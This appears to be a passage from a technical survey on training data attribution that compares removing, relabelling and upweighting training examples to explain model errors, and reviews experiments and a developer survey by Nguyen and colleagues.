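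| Method | Loans | Movie reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 67.0 | 138.5 | 49.3 |
| Removal, better method | 440.4 | 636.8 | 411.6 |
| Removal, simpler method | 965.4 | 712.8 | 768.6 |

The better removal method needed between 4.6 and 8.3 times as many examples as relabelling. We would expect roughly this from the two-class formula, since when a model gives a training example's own label a probability of 0.80, flipping the label has five times the effect of removing the example.

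These sizes are based on estimates, so testing them requires retraining the model. When the method returned a set, relabelling it and retraining changed the prediction in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset and features, with the lowest rate for essays and the highest for hate speech. The method returned a set for about 60% of the loan applications and nearly all of the movie reviews, so the success rate over all test inputs was lower, between 39% and 87%. These results do not support the claim in Yang, Xu and Yu's abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" flip a prediction.

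The sets can still help users contest a decision. In one test, Yang, Xu and Yu switched 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in the hate speech data. The retrained classifier then flagged the harmless sentence "We will never forget their heroism." as hate speech. The method traced the error to a single training text, "TRUTH NO LIE.", whose label had been switched to "hate". A user banned over the harmless sentence would have good reason to ask for a review.

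Small sets may also be a sign of label noise in general. Yang, Xu and Yu flipped increasing shares of the labels. Up to 30%, the average set shrank noticeably while the model's accuracy hardly fell.

### A large effect does not prove a wrong label

Relabelling a correctly labelled example can also fix an error. If a model misclassifies a sparrow on a fence as a wren, relabelling some of the training wrens on fences as "sparrow" may well correct the prediction, but it would also put false labels into the data. Yang, Xu and Yu acknowledge that someone could use their method in this way to overturn fair decisions.

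The problem also occurs without bad intent. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a network on the original MNIST collection of handwritten digits and examined a "4" that it had mistaken for a "2". Six of the ten most influential training images were correctly labelled twos that looked like the misclassified digit and increased its loss.

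Another experiment by Yang, Xu and Yu allows a rough measurement. They flipped 30% of the training labels, then searched for sets of training examples that would change the prediction for misclassified test inputs. The shares below are the average number of flipped labels in these sets divided by the average set size.

| | Loans | Movie reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling: average set size | 34.5 | 2.1 | 64.0 |
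| Relabelling: share with flipped labels | 34% | 38% | 87% |
| Better removal method: average set size | 72.6 | 3.9 | 125.2 |
| Better removal method: share with flipped labels | 63% | 46% | 83% |

Yang, Xu and Yu stress that relabelling leaves fewer examples to check than removal does, and the table shows this. But on the loan data, only about a third of the examples picked for relabelling had a flipped label, hardly more than the 30% expected in a random sample of loans. On two of the three datasets, the removal sets contained a higher share of flipped labels.

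Label change is insensitive to how well the model fits an example, which probably explains part of this. Mislabelled examples often have a high loss, which raises their removal scores. Under label change, an ordinary example can score just as high. This helps uncover well-fitted examples but makes wrong labels harder to find.

A developer who only wants better predictions may not need each new label to be true. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) uses estimated effects to relabel training examples that may be noisy, so that the model can still learn from them. According to Yang, Xu and Yu, this improved performance on test data. The method is poorly suited to anyone who needs the data to be correct, such as a hospital that will use the same records for other purposes.

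### Asking a person

One can also use the score to pick examples for a person to check, and let that person decide the label. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes CINCER, a system that does this with labelled examples as they arrive. For each example, CINCER subtracts the probability of the given label from the probability of the model's predicted class, and treats the example as suspicious if the difference is too large. If someone labels a new photograph "sparrow" and the model gives wren 0.80 and sparrow 0.10, the difference is 0.70.

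CINCER then picks a counter-example, the training photograph labelled "wren" whose removal would most increase the probability of "sparrow" for the new photograph. It asks the annotator to check both photographs. If the old one does show a wren, the new label is probably wrong. If it shows a sparrow that someone labelled "wren", the new label may have been flagged only because of that earlier mistake. Systems that check only new labels would leave the mistake in the training set.

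CINCER uses a removal score to choose the examples and a label change to repair them. Teso and colleagues found that the usual influence estimate gave unstable rankings, partly because wrong labels distort the curvature of the loss. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which can be computed from gradients alone and never has negative curvature. Using only the part of this matrix for the last layer worked best. In their experiments, checking the counter-examples as well as the suspicious examples substantially improved the data and models.

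The method depends on an annotator who can identify the right label. This is reasonable to expect for a bird or a handwritten digit, but less so for a loan decision, where the annotator may share the bias that produced the label.

### Comparing with trusted examples

Systematic errors are harder to find than isolated ones because the wrong labels are consistent with each other. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) illustrates this with a Harry Potter example. The training data record which Hogwarts graduates the Ministry of Magic hired, and the Ministry turned down well-educated students from non-magical families. A model trained on these records learns the bias, and no single record looks out of place.

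The DUTI method needs a few trusted items, examples whose labels experts have verified. In the illustration, two students are enough. DUTI looks for the smallest set of label changes that would make a retrained model classify the trusted items correctly and agree with the new training labels. Because it considers all the changes together, it does not have to assume that the effects of single changes add up.

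Trying every combination would take too long, so DUTI lets each training example have a split label, such as 30% "hired" and 70% "not hired". It then minimises the sum of three quantities:

- the average loss on the trusted items
- the average loss on the training examples with their new labels
- a penalty γ times the average share of the label moved away from the original class

The method starts with a penalty just low enough to permit some change and halves it each round. It flags every example whose largest share has moved to another class, and stops once it has flagged more examples than the expert is willing to check. The expert gets a list of the flagged examples, those flagged in earlier rounds first, with a suggested label for each, and decides which suggestions are right.

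DUTI can use the trusted items to flag a pattern that all the training data support, but only if those items contradict it. Two graduates whom the Ministry treated fairly would not reveal such a pattern. The method also assumes a model with a single best set of parameters, which rules out an ordinary neural network. Zhang and colleagues knew of no public dataset that recorded its wrong labels and their corrections, so they simulated plausible errors in real data.

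### Looking for a pattern across errors

Even without trusted training labels, a developer can check whether the high-scoring examples have something in common. Yang, Xu and Yu gave each loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and labelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. They searched for sets of training labels that, if changed, would correct the model's errors. For misclassified applicants with tag X, an average of 60% of the examples in these sets came from the falsely labelled group, compared with 23% for those with tag Y. This difference could help a developer find the group whose labels need checking, although many of the examples in the sets came from outside it.

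Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli looked for the same kind of fault, which they call labelling bias, by averaging influence scores over all misclassified test images. They took only the fours and nines from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the mislabelled nines and only 0.40% of the other images. With about 1,190 mislabelled images among 11,791, roughly 96% of the flagged images would be mislabelled.

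These were ordinary influence scores, not label-change scores. The conditions were also favourable, with only two classes, errors that all ran in one direction, and reliable test labels for identifying the model's mistakes. Jørgensen and colleagues repeated the experiment on chest X-rays, changing 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The false labels again tended to have higher scores, but the result was weaker than for the digits.

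## Upweighting: how the error changes when the example counts for more

Many errors come from what the training data lack. Suppose only one of the 30 training sparrows faces the camera, and the model misclassifies a sparrow seen from the front. Deleting the frontal photograph or changing its label would probably make the error worse. A developer who suspects that the model should have learnt more from the photograph can test this by upweighting it.

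Developers often suspect a gap of this kind. When Nguyen and colleagues sorted their survey answers by the type of attribution needed, missing data came up 26 times, label change 14 times and removing groups of examples 11 times. One developer complained that a class "was not representative enough", and many proposed collecting new photographs or making altered copies of existing ones.

### A substitute for new data

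A debugging tool cannot score examples that were never collected, but giving more weight to existing examples can at least restore the balance of the data. Koh and Liang removed 20 children from the hospital data, leaving three who had been readmitted and only one who had not. Giving the child who was not readmitted a weight of 21 would restore the original ratio of 21 such children to three who were. Removal and label change could do this only by discarding or falsifying correct records.

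However, the 20 deleted children differed from one another, and a weight of 21 only repeats one child's record. The model might associate the lower risk with some other feature of that child instead of with childhood. Similarly, if the only sparrow photographed from the front is on snow, upweighting that photograph may teach the model to associate snow with sparrows.

Extra weight can make a model's estimate for a class less reliable. Suppose a model relies on the average beak length of its 30 training sparrows. Adding nine new sparrows, chosen at random, would make this average as reliable as one over 39 birds. Giving one of the existing birds a weight of ten adds the same weight, but makes the average only as reliable as one over about 12 birds, because that bird now has about a quarter of the total weight.

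The score is therefore most useful as a hint about what data to collect. If upweighting the frontal sparrow reduces the error, it is worth looking for more frontal sparrows, but the score does not predict how much they would help.

### Small and large changes of weight

For very small changes, upweighting and removal are the same measurement with opposite signs. Multiplying an example's loss by a factor k adds a weight of (k − 1)/n to the average loss over n examples. Removal is the case k = 0, which adds −1/n, and a factor of ten adds 9/n. The influence function assumes that the effect is proportional to the added weight, so

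upweighting estimate = −(k − 1) × removal estimate

If the influence function gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.02 for removing the frontal sparrow, it gives an estimated fall of 0.18 for upweighting the sparrow tenfold. A developer can therefore use one ranking for both actions, choosing examples to remove from one end and examples to upweight from the other.

The real effect of upweighting an example tenfold can be very different from the estimate. In the earlier model that predicts a single number for the data 1, 2, 3 and 6, the estimated effect of removing the 6 was −0.75. Upweighting the 6 tenfold adds nine times its original weight, so the estimated effect is +6.75, which would bring the prediction from 3 to 9.75, far above every number in the data. The true weighted mean is 66/13, or 5.08. As the prediction approaches 6, the loss on that example falls and extra weight moves the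 prediction less, so no factor can move it past 6.

For a linear regression fitted by least squares, the influence estimate can be corrected exactly using the example's leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the model's prediction for an example depends on that example's own target value. When the example's weight is multiplied by k, the exact change in any prediction is the influence estimate divided by 1 + (k − 1)h. The divisor is 1 − h for removal (k = 0), so the estimate is too small, and 1 + 9h for a factor of ten, so the estimate is too large. The table compares the exact effects of the two actions.

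| Leverage of the example | Effect of tenfold upweighting, as a multiple of the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −9.0 |
| 0.01 | −8.2 |
| 0.10 | −4.3 |
| 0.25 | −2.1 |
| 0.50 | −0.8 |
| 0.90 | −0.1 |

An example in the middle of a large dataset has a leverage close to 0, and the rule of minus nine holds. Unusual examples have high leverage because few others resemble them. Above a leverage of 0.44, deleting the example changes the predictions more than giving it ten times the weight. A larger factor also affects the ranking, because it reduces the scores of high-leverage examples relative to the rest.

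Neural networks have no such exact formula, but the same thing happens when they memorise an example. Upweighting the memorised photograph from the section on removal could lower its loss by at most 0.01, whereas removing it would raise the loss by far more. Upweighting therefore tends to give low scores to examples the model already fits well, even when the developer retrains the model instead of estimating the effect.

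### Weights as a repair

Statisticians weighted data long before anyone used weights to explain errors. Importance weighting gives each example a weight equal to how common its kind is in use divided by how common that kind is in the training set. If sparrows make up 5% of the training photographs but 20% of those that users take, each sparrow photograph gets a weight of four. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, explain why this works for simple models. A straight line can't fit a curved relationship everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits best.

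Later methods choose weights for individual examples. Ren and colleagues (2018) learn them from a clean validation set. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) says such methods aim to train more robust deep models. "Just Train Twice" (Liu and colleagues, 2021) raises the weight of examples that a first model misclassified. Li and Liu (2022) use influence estimates to choose weights that make a classifier fairer.

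Weights can also do the work of label corrections. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, consider labels from people who try to be accurate but are biased against a group, such as loan officers who approve too few of its members. They assume that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as that amount of bias permits. If a fair classifier should approve the group at the same rate as everyone, each example's weight is

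- e^(λc) / (1 + e^(λc)) if the label is "approved"
- 1 / (1 + e^(λc)) if the label is "declined"

Here c is 1/Z − 1 for members of the group and −1 for other applicants, and Z is the group's share of all applicants. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. The method finds it by repeating four steps:

1. Compare the classifier's approval rate for the group with its overall approval rate.
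2. Raise λ if the group's rate is too low and lower it if the rate is too high, in proportion to the gap.
3. Compute the new weights.
4. Retrain the classifier with these weights.

Suppose the group makes up a quarter of the applicants and λ has reached 0.2. An approved member then has a weight of 0.65 and a declined member 0.35. If the loan officers approved 40% of the members with a certain income and credit history, the weighted share is 55%, which is the rate the classifier learns. For applicants outside the group with the same 40% approval rate, the weighted share falls to 35%.

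Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumption, training with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of applicants. They also report better results than earlier methods on standard fairness datasets. They leave the labels unchanged partly because a court might regard training on changed labels as training on falsified data.

The correction works only if the data include both approved and declined applicants of the same kind. If the officers declined every applicant with a certain income and history, there is no approval to upweight, and the developer would have to change labels or collect new records. The correction can also fail if the model can memorise each applicant separately, because it can then reproduce every biased label whatever the weights.

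### Networks that fit all their training data

The main objection to upweighting in deep learning is that a large network can often classify every training example correctly, leaving no mistakes that reweighting could shift from some examples to others.

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small images of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256 times as much weight on the dogs to 256 times as much on the cats, and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect.

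The differently weighted models also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that had the same example weights but different random starting values. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote of nine models for each weighting, which removes some of the training noise. Even so, an extreme change in the example weights had no more visible effect than a new random start.

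The effect faded slowly. BERT, a pretrained language model, usually learns a new task in three or four passes over the data. But when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognise paraphrases, the predictions of the models trained with the most extreme example weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

The cause lies in the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Once a model is confident about an example, the loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin by which the true class's raw score leads. Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives

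w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of ten therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin. That matters when the margins are around 3. But a network that fits all its data can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its raw scores, and subtracting 2.3 makes little difference once the margins reach 100.

A model with a single input x shows how this affects the decision boundary. Its raw score is ax + b, and it is trained on one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1. Without weights, the boundary lies halfway between them, at 0. If the positive example has a weight of ten, the loss e^(−m) is smallest when b is 1.15, which puts the boundary at −1.15/a. With a = 5 it lies at −0.23, and with a = 50 at −0.023. As training continues and a grows, the boundary moves back toward 0.

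In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) worked out the theory behind the experiments. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, regardless of the weights. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) gave an argument for whole-number weights. A weight of ten is the same as ten copies of the example, and extra copies do not change which examples are nearest or where they are.

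The result holds for any weight above zero, so it doesn't cover removal, which sets the weight to zero. Deleting one of the nearest examples can widen the gap and move the boundary, even though upweighting that example leaves the boundary where it was. If upweighting the frontal sparrow has almost no effect on a network trained this way, the model may still need more data like it, because new frontal sparrows would lie in new places and could move the boundary.

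### When weights still have an effect

Weights matter if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two kinds and ten each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by training step 40, but couldn't tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

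They explain this with a simplified network that learns a distinction at a speed proportional to how strongly the labels express it. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times as fast as the rare ones, or 3.2 times as fast for a tenfold imbalance. Suitable weights make the speeds roughly equal, but the simplified network eventually reaches the same solution with or without them.

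Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation also preserves some of the effect. It penalises large parameters, which keeps the raw scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not help. The example weights also continued to matter in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, though Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

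The bird classifier trained for only ten passes, with a penalty on large parameters, so its upweighting scores probably reflect a real effect, but their size depends on these settings. Byrd and Lipton object that developers have no principled way to choose the penalty or stopping time that would produce the weighting they want. The scores have the same problem, because a photograph could look important after ten passes and irrelevant after 1,000.

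Wang and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. They argue that weights fail because cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the margin m grows, so they use a loss that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/m. In the model with one input, this puts the boundary at −0.52 for a weight of ten, however large a becomes. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Changing the loss is useful for repairing a model but less useful for explaining an existing error, because a model trained with another loss may not make the same error.

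Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, which often has too few parameters to fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work in this case but that the usual choice is too small. For two classes, the usual weight for the rare class is the ratio of the class sizes. Let π be the rare class's share of the data, r the ratio (1 − π)/π, and δ the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. In their simplified model, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

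r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

One test of the formula used photographs of celebrities, 21% of whom had straight hair. The usual weight is 3.8. Only about three dimensions of the network's features mattered, so with 20 retraining images the formula gives 5.3. This weight led to a much lower error rate for whichever of the two classes was classified worse. With 1,000 images the two weights are nearly the same, and neither was the best in the experiment.

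The formula also implies that no weight can make the error rates equal if δ is larger than 2π. In the hair example, the developer would need at least eight images before a larger weight could equalize the error rates.

### Outliers and wrong labels

Upweighting makes the model learn more from an example, even if the example is wrong. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records and all repaid, but one is wrongly listed as a defaulter. A logistic regression without a penalty estimates the risk of default at 1%. If the developer gives the false record a weight of ten, the estimate rises to 9%.

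The scores do not measure whether upweighting an example would cause other errors. Suppose the training set contains a wren labelled "sparrow" that looks much like the misclassified sparrow. Giving this photograph more weight pushes the prediction for similar birds towards "sparrow", so the photograph gets a strongly negative score and appears near the top of the list. Upweighting it may correct the error but make the model misclassify real wrens.

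Examples with a high loss are particularly risky to upweight because, as Koh and Liang note, they can dominate the parameters even without extra weight. Some are rare but valid examples that the model should learn more from, but others are mislabelled and should teach it nothing. A method that upweights every misclassified example gives more weight to both kinds. Stopping early does not remove this risk, because it preserves the effect of harmful weights as well as useful ones.

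Someone therefore needs to look at an example before giving it more weight, and to check the retrained model on other inputs. Some of the developers surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues worried that changing the data to correct one error could alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, and others cared more about overall accuracy than about the model's error on one bird.

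## No fixed notion: relevance depends on the suspected cause of the error

Each action suits a different suspected cause. For example, a developer might use removal for outdated records, label change for wrong labels, and upweighting for too few examples of a kind. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three should be the general definition of relevance. In their view, the definition should fit the developer's hypothesis about the error, so attribution tools should adapt to the developer.

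They also object that researchers have concentrated on estimating the leave-one-out score with less computation. They knew of no work that had asked users whether they needed the score. They see the same pattern in early work on feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input instead of the training examples. So they started with practitioners, whom they interviewed in 2023 and surveyed in 2024.

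### The interviews

Between June and September 2023, the researchers interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning outside academia, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They recruited from their own network, looking for people in fields that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care and employment. Six developed models, three of them in health care and the others for self-driving cars, telecommunications and automated image analysis. The other four used models in hospitals or human resources. The abstract of a later revision of the paper counts only the six developers.

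None of the ten interviewees knew of training data attribution, so the interviews could show how they look for the causes of errors and what they think of the idea of attribution, but not how people use it.

The four users had little interest in training data. Some pointed out that they could not change the data, and a doctor called looking into them a luxury there was no time for. This doctor had tried heatmaps that highlight part of a lung image, but they did not explain why the model had chosen one diagnosis over another that affects the same region, according to an earlier paper on the same interviews, *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023).

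The developers mostly used standard models and spent their time on the dataset. Two of them checked the data before the model whenever something went wrong. Besides wrong labels, the developers described missing entries, measurements in the wrong unit, dates that the software read as whole numbers, and data that had changed since training.

They disagreed about which training examples they would want to see. Some wanted faulty or unusual examples, and others wanted examples similar to the test input. One was interested in examples close to the decision boundary and examples the model was most sure about. Another doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted relevant data at "collection level".

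### Ninety possible settings

Nguyen and colleagues turned these answers into what they call a design space, with one axis each for the action, the metric and the number of training examples. Their survey tool offered three actions, three metrics and any number of examples from one to ten, which makes 90 settings. The traditional leave-one-out score is the setting that combines removal, loss and one example.

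The tool offered fewer actions than the developers had described. In the interviews, changing data included filling in missing values and converting units, but the only values the tool could change were labels. It also could not add new data and offered upweighting instead. A developer who suspected that some loan amounts were in the wrong currency would have found no action for converting them.

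### How the survey worked

The survey ran from June to August 2024. Nguyen and colleagues advertised it on social media and asked their contacts to pass it on (snowball sampling). They received 34 responses and discarded three that were too short or made no sense. Most of the remaining 31 participants had one to five years' experience with machine learning, and 18 worked in industry. Each received €25.

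Participants imagined working, in random order, for a company building an app around the bird classifier and for a bank with the loan approval model. For the bank, Nguyen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 800 of the 1,000 applications in the German credit dataset, using six features such as the applicant's age and credit history, and kept the other 200 for testing.

In each scenario, the participant saw one test example that the model had misclassified, drawn from a pool of nine bird errors or six loan errors that represented the most common confusions. The tool showed training examples next to it, along with the effect of altering them. Participants could try different settings before submitting the one they found most useful for understanding the error. They then explained in their own words why they thought the model had made the error and how they would fix it.

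Nguyen and colleagues computed the effects in advance, by retraining instead of using influence functions:

1. They altered one training example, by removing it, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight, and retrained the model. Doing this for every example and action took 900 runs for the birds and 2,400 for the loans.
2. For each test error, they recorded the average change in each metric over three checkpoints saved during training.
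3. They discarded training examples whose effect was not statistically significant, with a threshold of p = 0.05.
4. They ranked the rest from the most to the least favourable change and kept the top ten for each error, action and metric.
5. They altered the top examples together as a group, retrained the model and displayed the actual effect of the whole group.

A favourable change is one that reduces the error, such as a fall in loss. The tool therefore listed the examples that would help most if altered, rather than those with the largest effect in either direction.

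The last step measured group effects correctly, without assuming that individual effects add up. However, the groups consisted of examples that had scored well one at a time. Near-duplicates with leave-one-out scores of zero would not be selected for removal, so the tool could miss the groups that matter most.

### What the developers chose

Two scenarios for 31 people should give 62 choices, but the published percentages correspond to 61, with one choice missing from the bird scenario. The numbers of people below are converted from those percentages.

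| Choice | Birds | Loans | Both | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | 11 | 13 | 24 | 39.34% |
| Removal | 10 | 13 | 23 | 37.70% |
| Label change | 9 | 5 | 14 | 22.95% |
| Loss | 18 | 11 | 29 | 47.54% |
| Probability of the true class | 9 | 7 | 16 | 26.23% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 3 | 13 | 16 | 26.23% |
| Ten examples | 20 | 19 | 39 | 63.93% |
| Three to nine examples | 10 | 12 | 22 | 36.07% |
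| One or two examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the choices on each axis differed from an even split. They found no significant preference for any action or metric, but a clear preference for ten examples.

The survey gives a reason to doubt the use of single examples, but not the use of removal or the loss. Nobody chose the traditional leave-one-out setting, which combines removal, the loss and a single example. With 90 settings and 61 choices, there would be about an even chance of this even if everyone had chosen at random. It is more telling that nobody chose a single example with any action or metric, since random choices would have produced about six such cases. By Nguyen and colleagues' count, participants chose removal and loss together, with more than one example, 11 times, which is what we would expect from how often they chose each separately.

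The results for the metrics are harder to interpret, because the finding of no significant preference is hard to reconcile with the counts. In the bird scenario, 18 of 30 participants chose the loss and only three chose the probability of the predicted class. An ordinary chi-squared test against an even split gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.03 after correcting for nine tests (three axes, for birds, loans and both together).

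The preference may also rest on a misunderstanding. One participant chose the loss because it "contains information on all classes". But for a single trained model, the loss carries the same information as the probability of the true class. These two metrics account for 27 of the 30 bird choices. In the loan scenario, which has only two classes, all three metrics carry the same information for a single model, so a developer who preferred one was mostly choosing how to display the result. Several found probabilities easier to read than the loss.

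### Why developers wanted groups

Participants who wanted more than one example said that a group gives a better overview of the error and lets the developer check whether a suspicion holds. Some also thought the effect of a group would be more reliable. Others wanted the group small enough to inspect, or feared that altering too many examples would change the whole model and make the explanation meaningless.

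Nguyen and colleagues take this as a clear need for group attribution, but participants who chose ten examples got both ten photographs to look at and the joint effect of altering them. Someone who only wanted an overview could get it by reading the top ten entries in a list of leave-one-out scores. The choices therefore do not show how many participants wanted the joint effect. They also do not show whether ten examples are enough, because Nguyen and colleagues capped the number at ten to save computation.

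The examples in each group had nothing in common except high scores. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future tools should form groups that make sense to developers, for example by true or predicted class. A developer would learn more about a misleading background from a group of photographs of wrens on fences than from ten photographs with no visible connection.

Some participants also wanted to group the errors themselves. If the model has learned to associate fences with wrens, it has probably made other mistakes like the misclassified sparrow, and these would help to reveal the pattern. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem with language models, which is that scores based on a single test example can favour training texts with a similar form over those with a similar meaning. Its method uses interpretable structures inside the model to trace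 more abstract behaviour.

### Which suspicions go with which actions

The main evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' position is the participants' written answers. Two researchers sorted these into themes, which included eight hypotheses about the error and 13 proposed actions. Participants often mentioned a hypothesis together with an action that fitted it. For example, those who thought the training photographs lacked variety often suggested collecting or generating specific new ones.

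The paper spells out few of these pairings. The table matches the other hypotheses with the actions whose descriptions address the same problem.

| Suspected cause | Proposed action | Closest action in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Remove the examples, correct their labels, or fix the labelling process | Removal or label change |
| Too little variety within a class | Collect specific new examples, generate them, or alter copies of existing ones | Upweighting, as a substitute |
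| Imbalance between classes | Resample or reweight the data | Upweighting |
| Too few examples overall | Collect any new data | Upweighting, as a weak substitute |
| A misleading feature | Find out which features misled the model before acting | None |
| Unfinished or badly tuned training | Adjust the training process | None |

The two remaining hypotheses were that the bird's features resembled those of another class, and that two classes overlapped so much that the data might lack the features that separate them. No action in the paper clearly corresponds to either hypothesis. Upweighting photographs that show distinguishing marks would make sense if such photographs exist, and some participants proposed upweighting to make the model learn particular features. Participants also suggested changing the model's architecture or the input features, which scores for training examples cannot evaluate.

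Removal addresses only one of the causes in the table, yet 23 of the 61 choices were for removal. Some participants said they preferred it because it shows the causal effect of including an example. One developer wanted to use it to find out whether certain examples "were causing confusion within the model", whatever the eventual repair might be. These answers suggest that the choice of action doesn't depend only on the suspected cause, and they support removal as a general way to look for causes.

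### How strong the evidence is

The order of the questions is a problem for this argument. Participants explored the tool and chose a setting before they wrote down what they thought had caused the error. The training examples on the screen may have suggested the hypothesis, or participants may have looked for one that justified their choice. A stronger test would record the hypothesis first. The 2024 version of the paper also does not report how often each hypothesis occurred with each chosen action, or whether participants who suspected different causes in the two scenarios switched actions between them.

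The sample was small, and people recruited through contacts may have similar training and habits. The combined test also treats two choices by the same person as independent. This hardly affects the result for the number of examples, because the preference for ten was significant in each scenario separately, where each person chose only once. But for the actions, the 61 choices contain less information than they would if 61 different people had made them.

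Failing to find a preference does not prove that developers value the three actions equally. Suppose half of all developers preferred upweighting and the rest were evenly split between removal and label change. Even with 61 independent choices, a chi-squared test would miss this preference about 30% of the time without a correction for multiple tests, and more than half the time with a correction for nine tests.

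Some participants tried all the options and submitted the one with the largest improvement, so their choices reflect the size of the effects shown on the screen, which depends on the tool's design. Tenfold upweighting can have a much larger effect than removal, and altering ten examples usually has more effect than altering one. This could partly explain why upweighting and altering ten examples were the most popular options.

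The design may also have discouraged developers from choosing label change. The tool only guessed the new labels, so the list could include correctly labelled photographs with implausible new labels. A developer who wanted to find real annotation mistakes had little reason to choose this option, even though correcting labels was one of the most natural repairs.

Finally, the survey measured what developers found useful, not whether it helped them. Nobody repaired a model or had to show their explanation of the error was right. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and the conditions laboratory-like, and they put more weight on the written answers than on the numbers. The study supports the claim that developers have different questions about errors more strongly than the claim that answering those questions leads to better repairs.

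### The case for a shared definition

Defining relevance by removal gives researchers a common way to test attribution methods, an advantage that a survey of preferences cannot measure. Bae, Lin and colleagues observe in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* that many of these methods aim to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one or more examples were removed. Researchers can therefore retrain a model without those examples and see which method predicted the change best. If every method had its own notion of relevance, this test would be impossible, and nobody could tell whether the field was improving.

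*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* makes a similar complaint about explainability research in general. It argues that progress is hard to judge when research has neither clear definitions and evaluations nor a clear connection to real tasks. Defenders of removal can cite the need for definitions, and Nguyen and colleagues can cite the need for real tasks.

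Researchers could also base a shared definition on label changes or upweighting. They would have to agree on a rule for choosing new labels or a factor for upweighting, and could then test estimates of these effects by retraining in the same way. Removal is easier to agree on because it requires no such choice. That is a reason to use it as a standard for comparing methods, but it does not mean every developer should use it to investigate an error. A library could compare its estimates on removal and still let developers choose another action.

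Removal can also be the wrong standard when nobody can repeat the original training run. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) consider developers who have only the finished model, without the training algorithm or any checkpoints. They propose measuring how sensitive this model is to individual training examples by training it further, with suitable adjustment and averaging. Different methods can still try to approximate this shared definition, but it depends on what the developer can access instead of the suspected cause of the error.

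Choosing the action based on the suspected cause risks missing the real one. Suppose a developer thinks the bird classifier has seen too few sparrows photographed from the front, when someone has actually labelled several such photographs "wren". The developer chooses upweighting, and the tool lists correctly labelled sparrows, because giving them more weight pushes similar photographs towards "sparrow". The list seems to confirm the suspicion. The mislabelled photographs are not on it, because upweighting them would make the error worse, but they could well top the list for removal or label change.

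A ranking always puts some examples at the top, even if the hypothesis behind it is wrong. Developers can guard against being misled by also checking the scores for the action that fits a rival explanation, and then looking at the examples themselves. Nguyen and colleagues' tool made this easy because participants could switch between actions. A tool that showed only the scores matching the developer's suspected cause would make it harder to discover that the suspicion was wrong.

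### Fixed actions in later tools

Later tools have given developers more choice about which output to explain, but not necessarily about which change to the training data to consider. *LLM ATTRIBUTOR* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for language model developers that estimates how giving each training text more weight during fine-tuning would affect the probability of a generated text. The developer can select the words to explain and compare them with an alternative.

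In one example, a model is asked what caused the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii. It sometimes answers dry weather, but often repeats a conspiracy theory that the cause was directed-energy weapons. The developer selects the words about weapons, enters dry weather as the alternative, and sees which training texts support each explanation. The text with the highest score for the conspiracy theory is a social media post that spreads it.

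The library lists the texts with the highest and lowest scores, summarises them in ten keywords, and shows how the scores are distributed over the whole training set. This gives developers some of the overview that the survey participants wanted, without computing the effect of a group. Developers can also replace the method that estimates the scores. But the standard score always measures the effect of upweighting, so a developer who wants to delete the post has to infer the effect of removal from that score. Lee and colleagues describe how the tool works but report no test of whether it helps developers.

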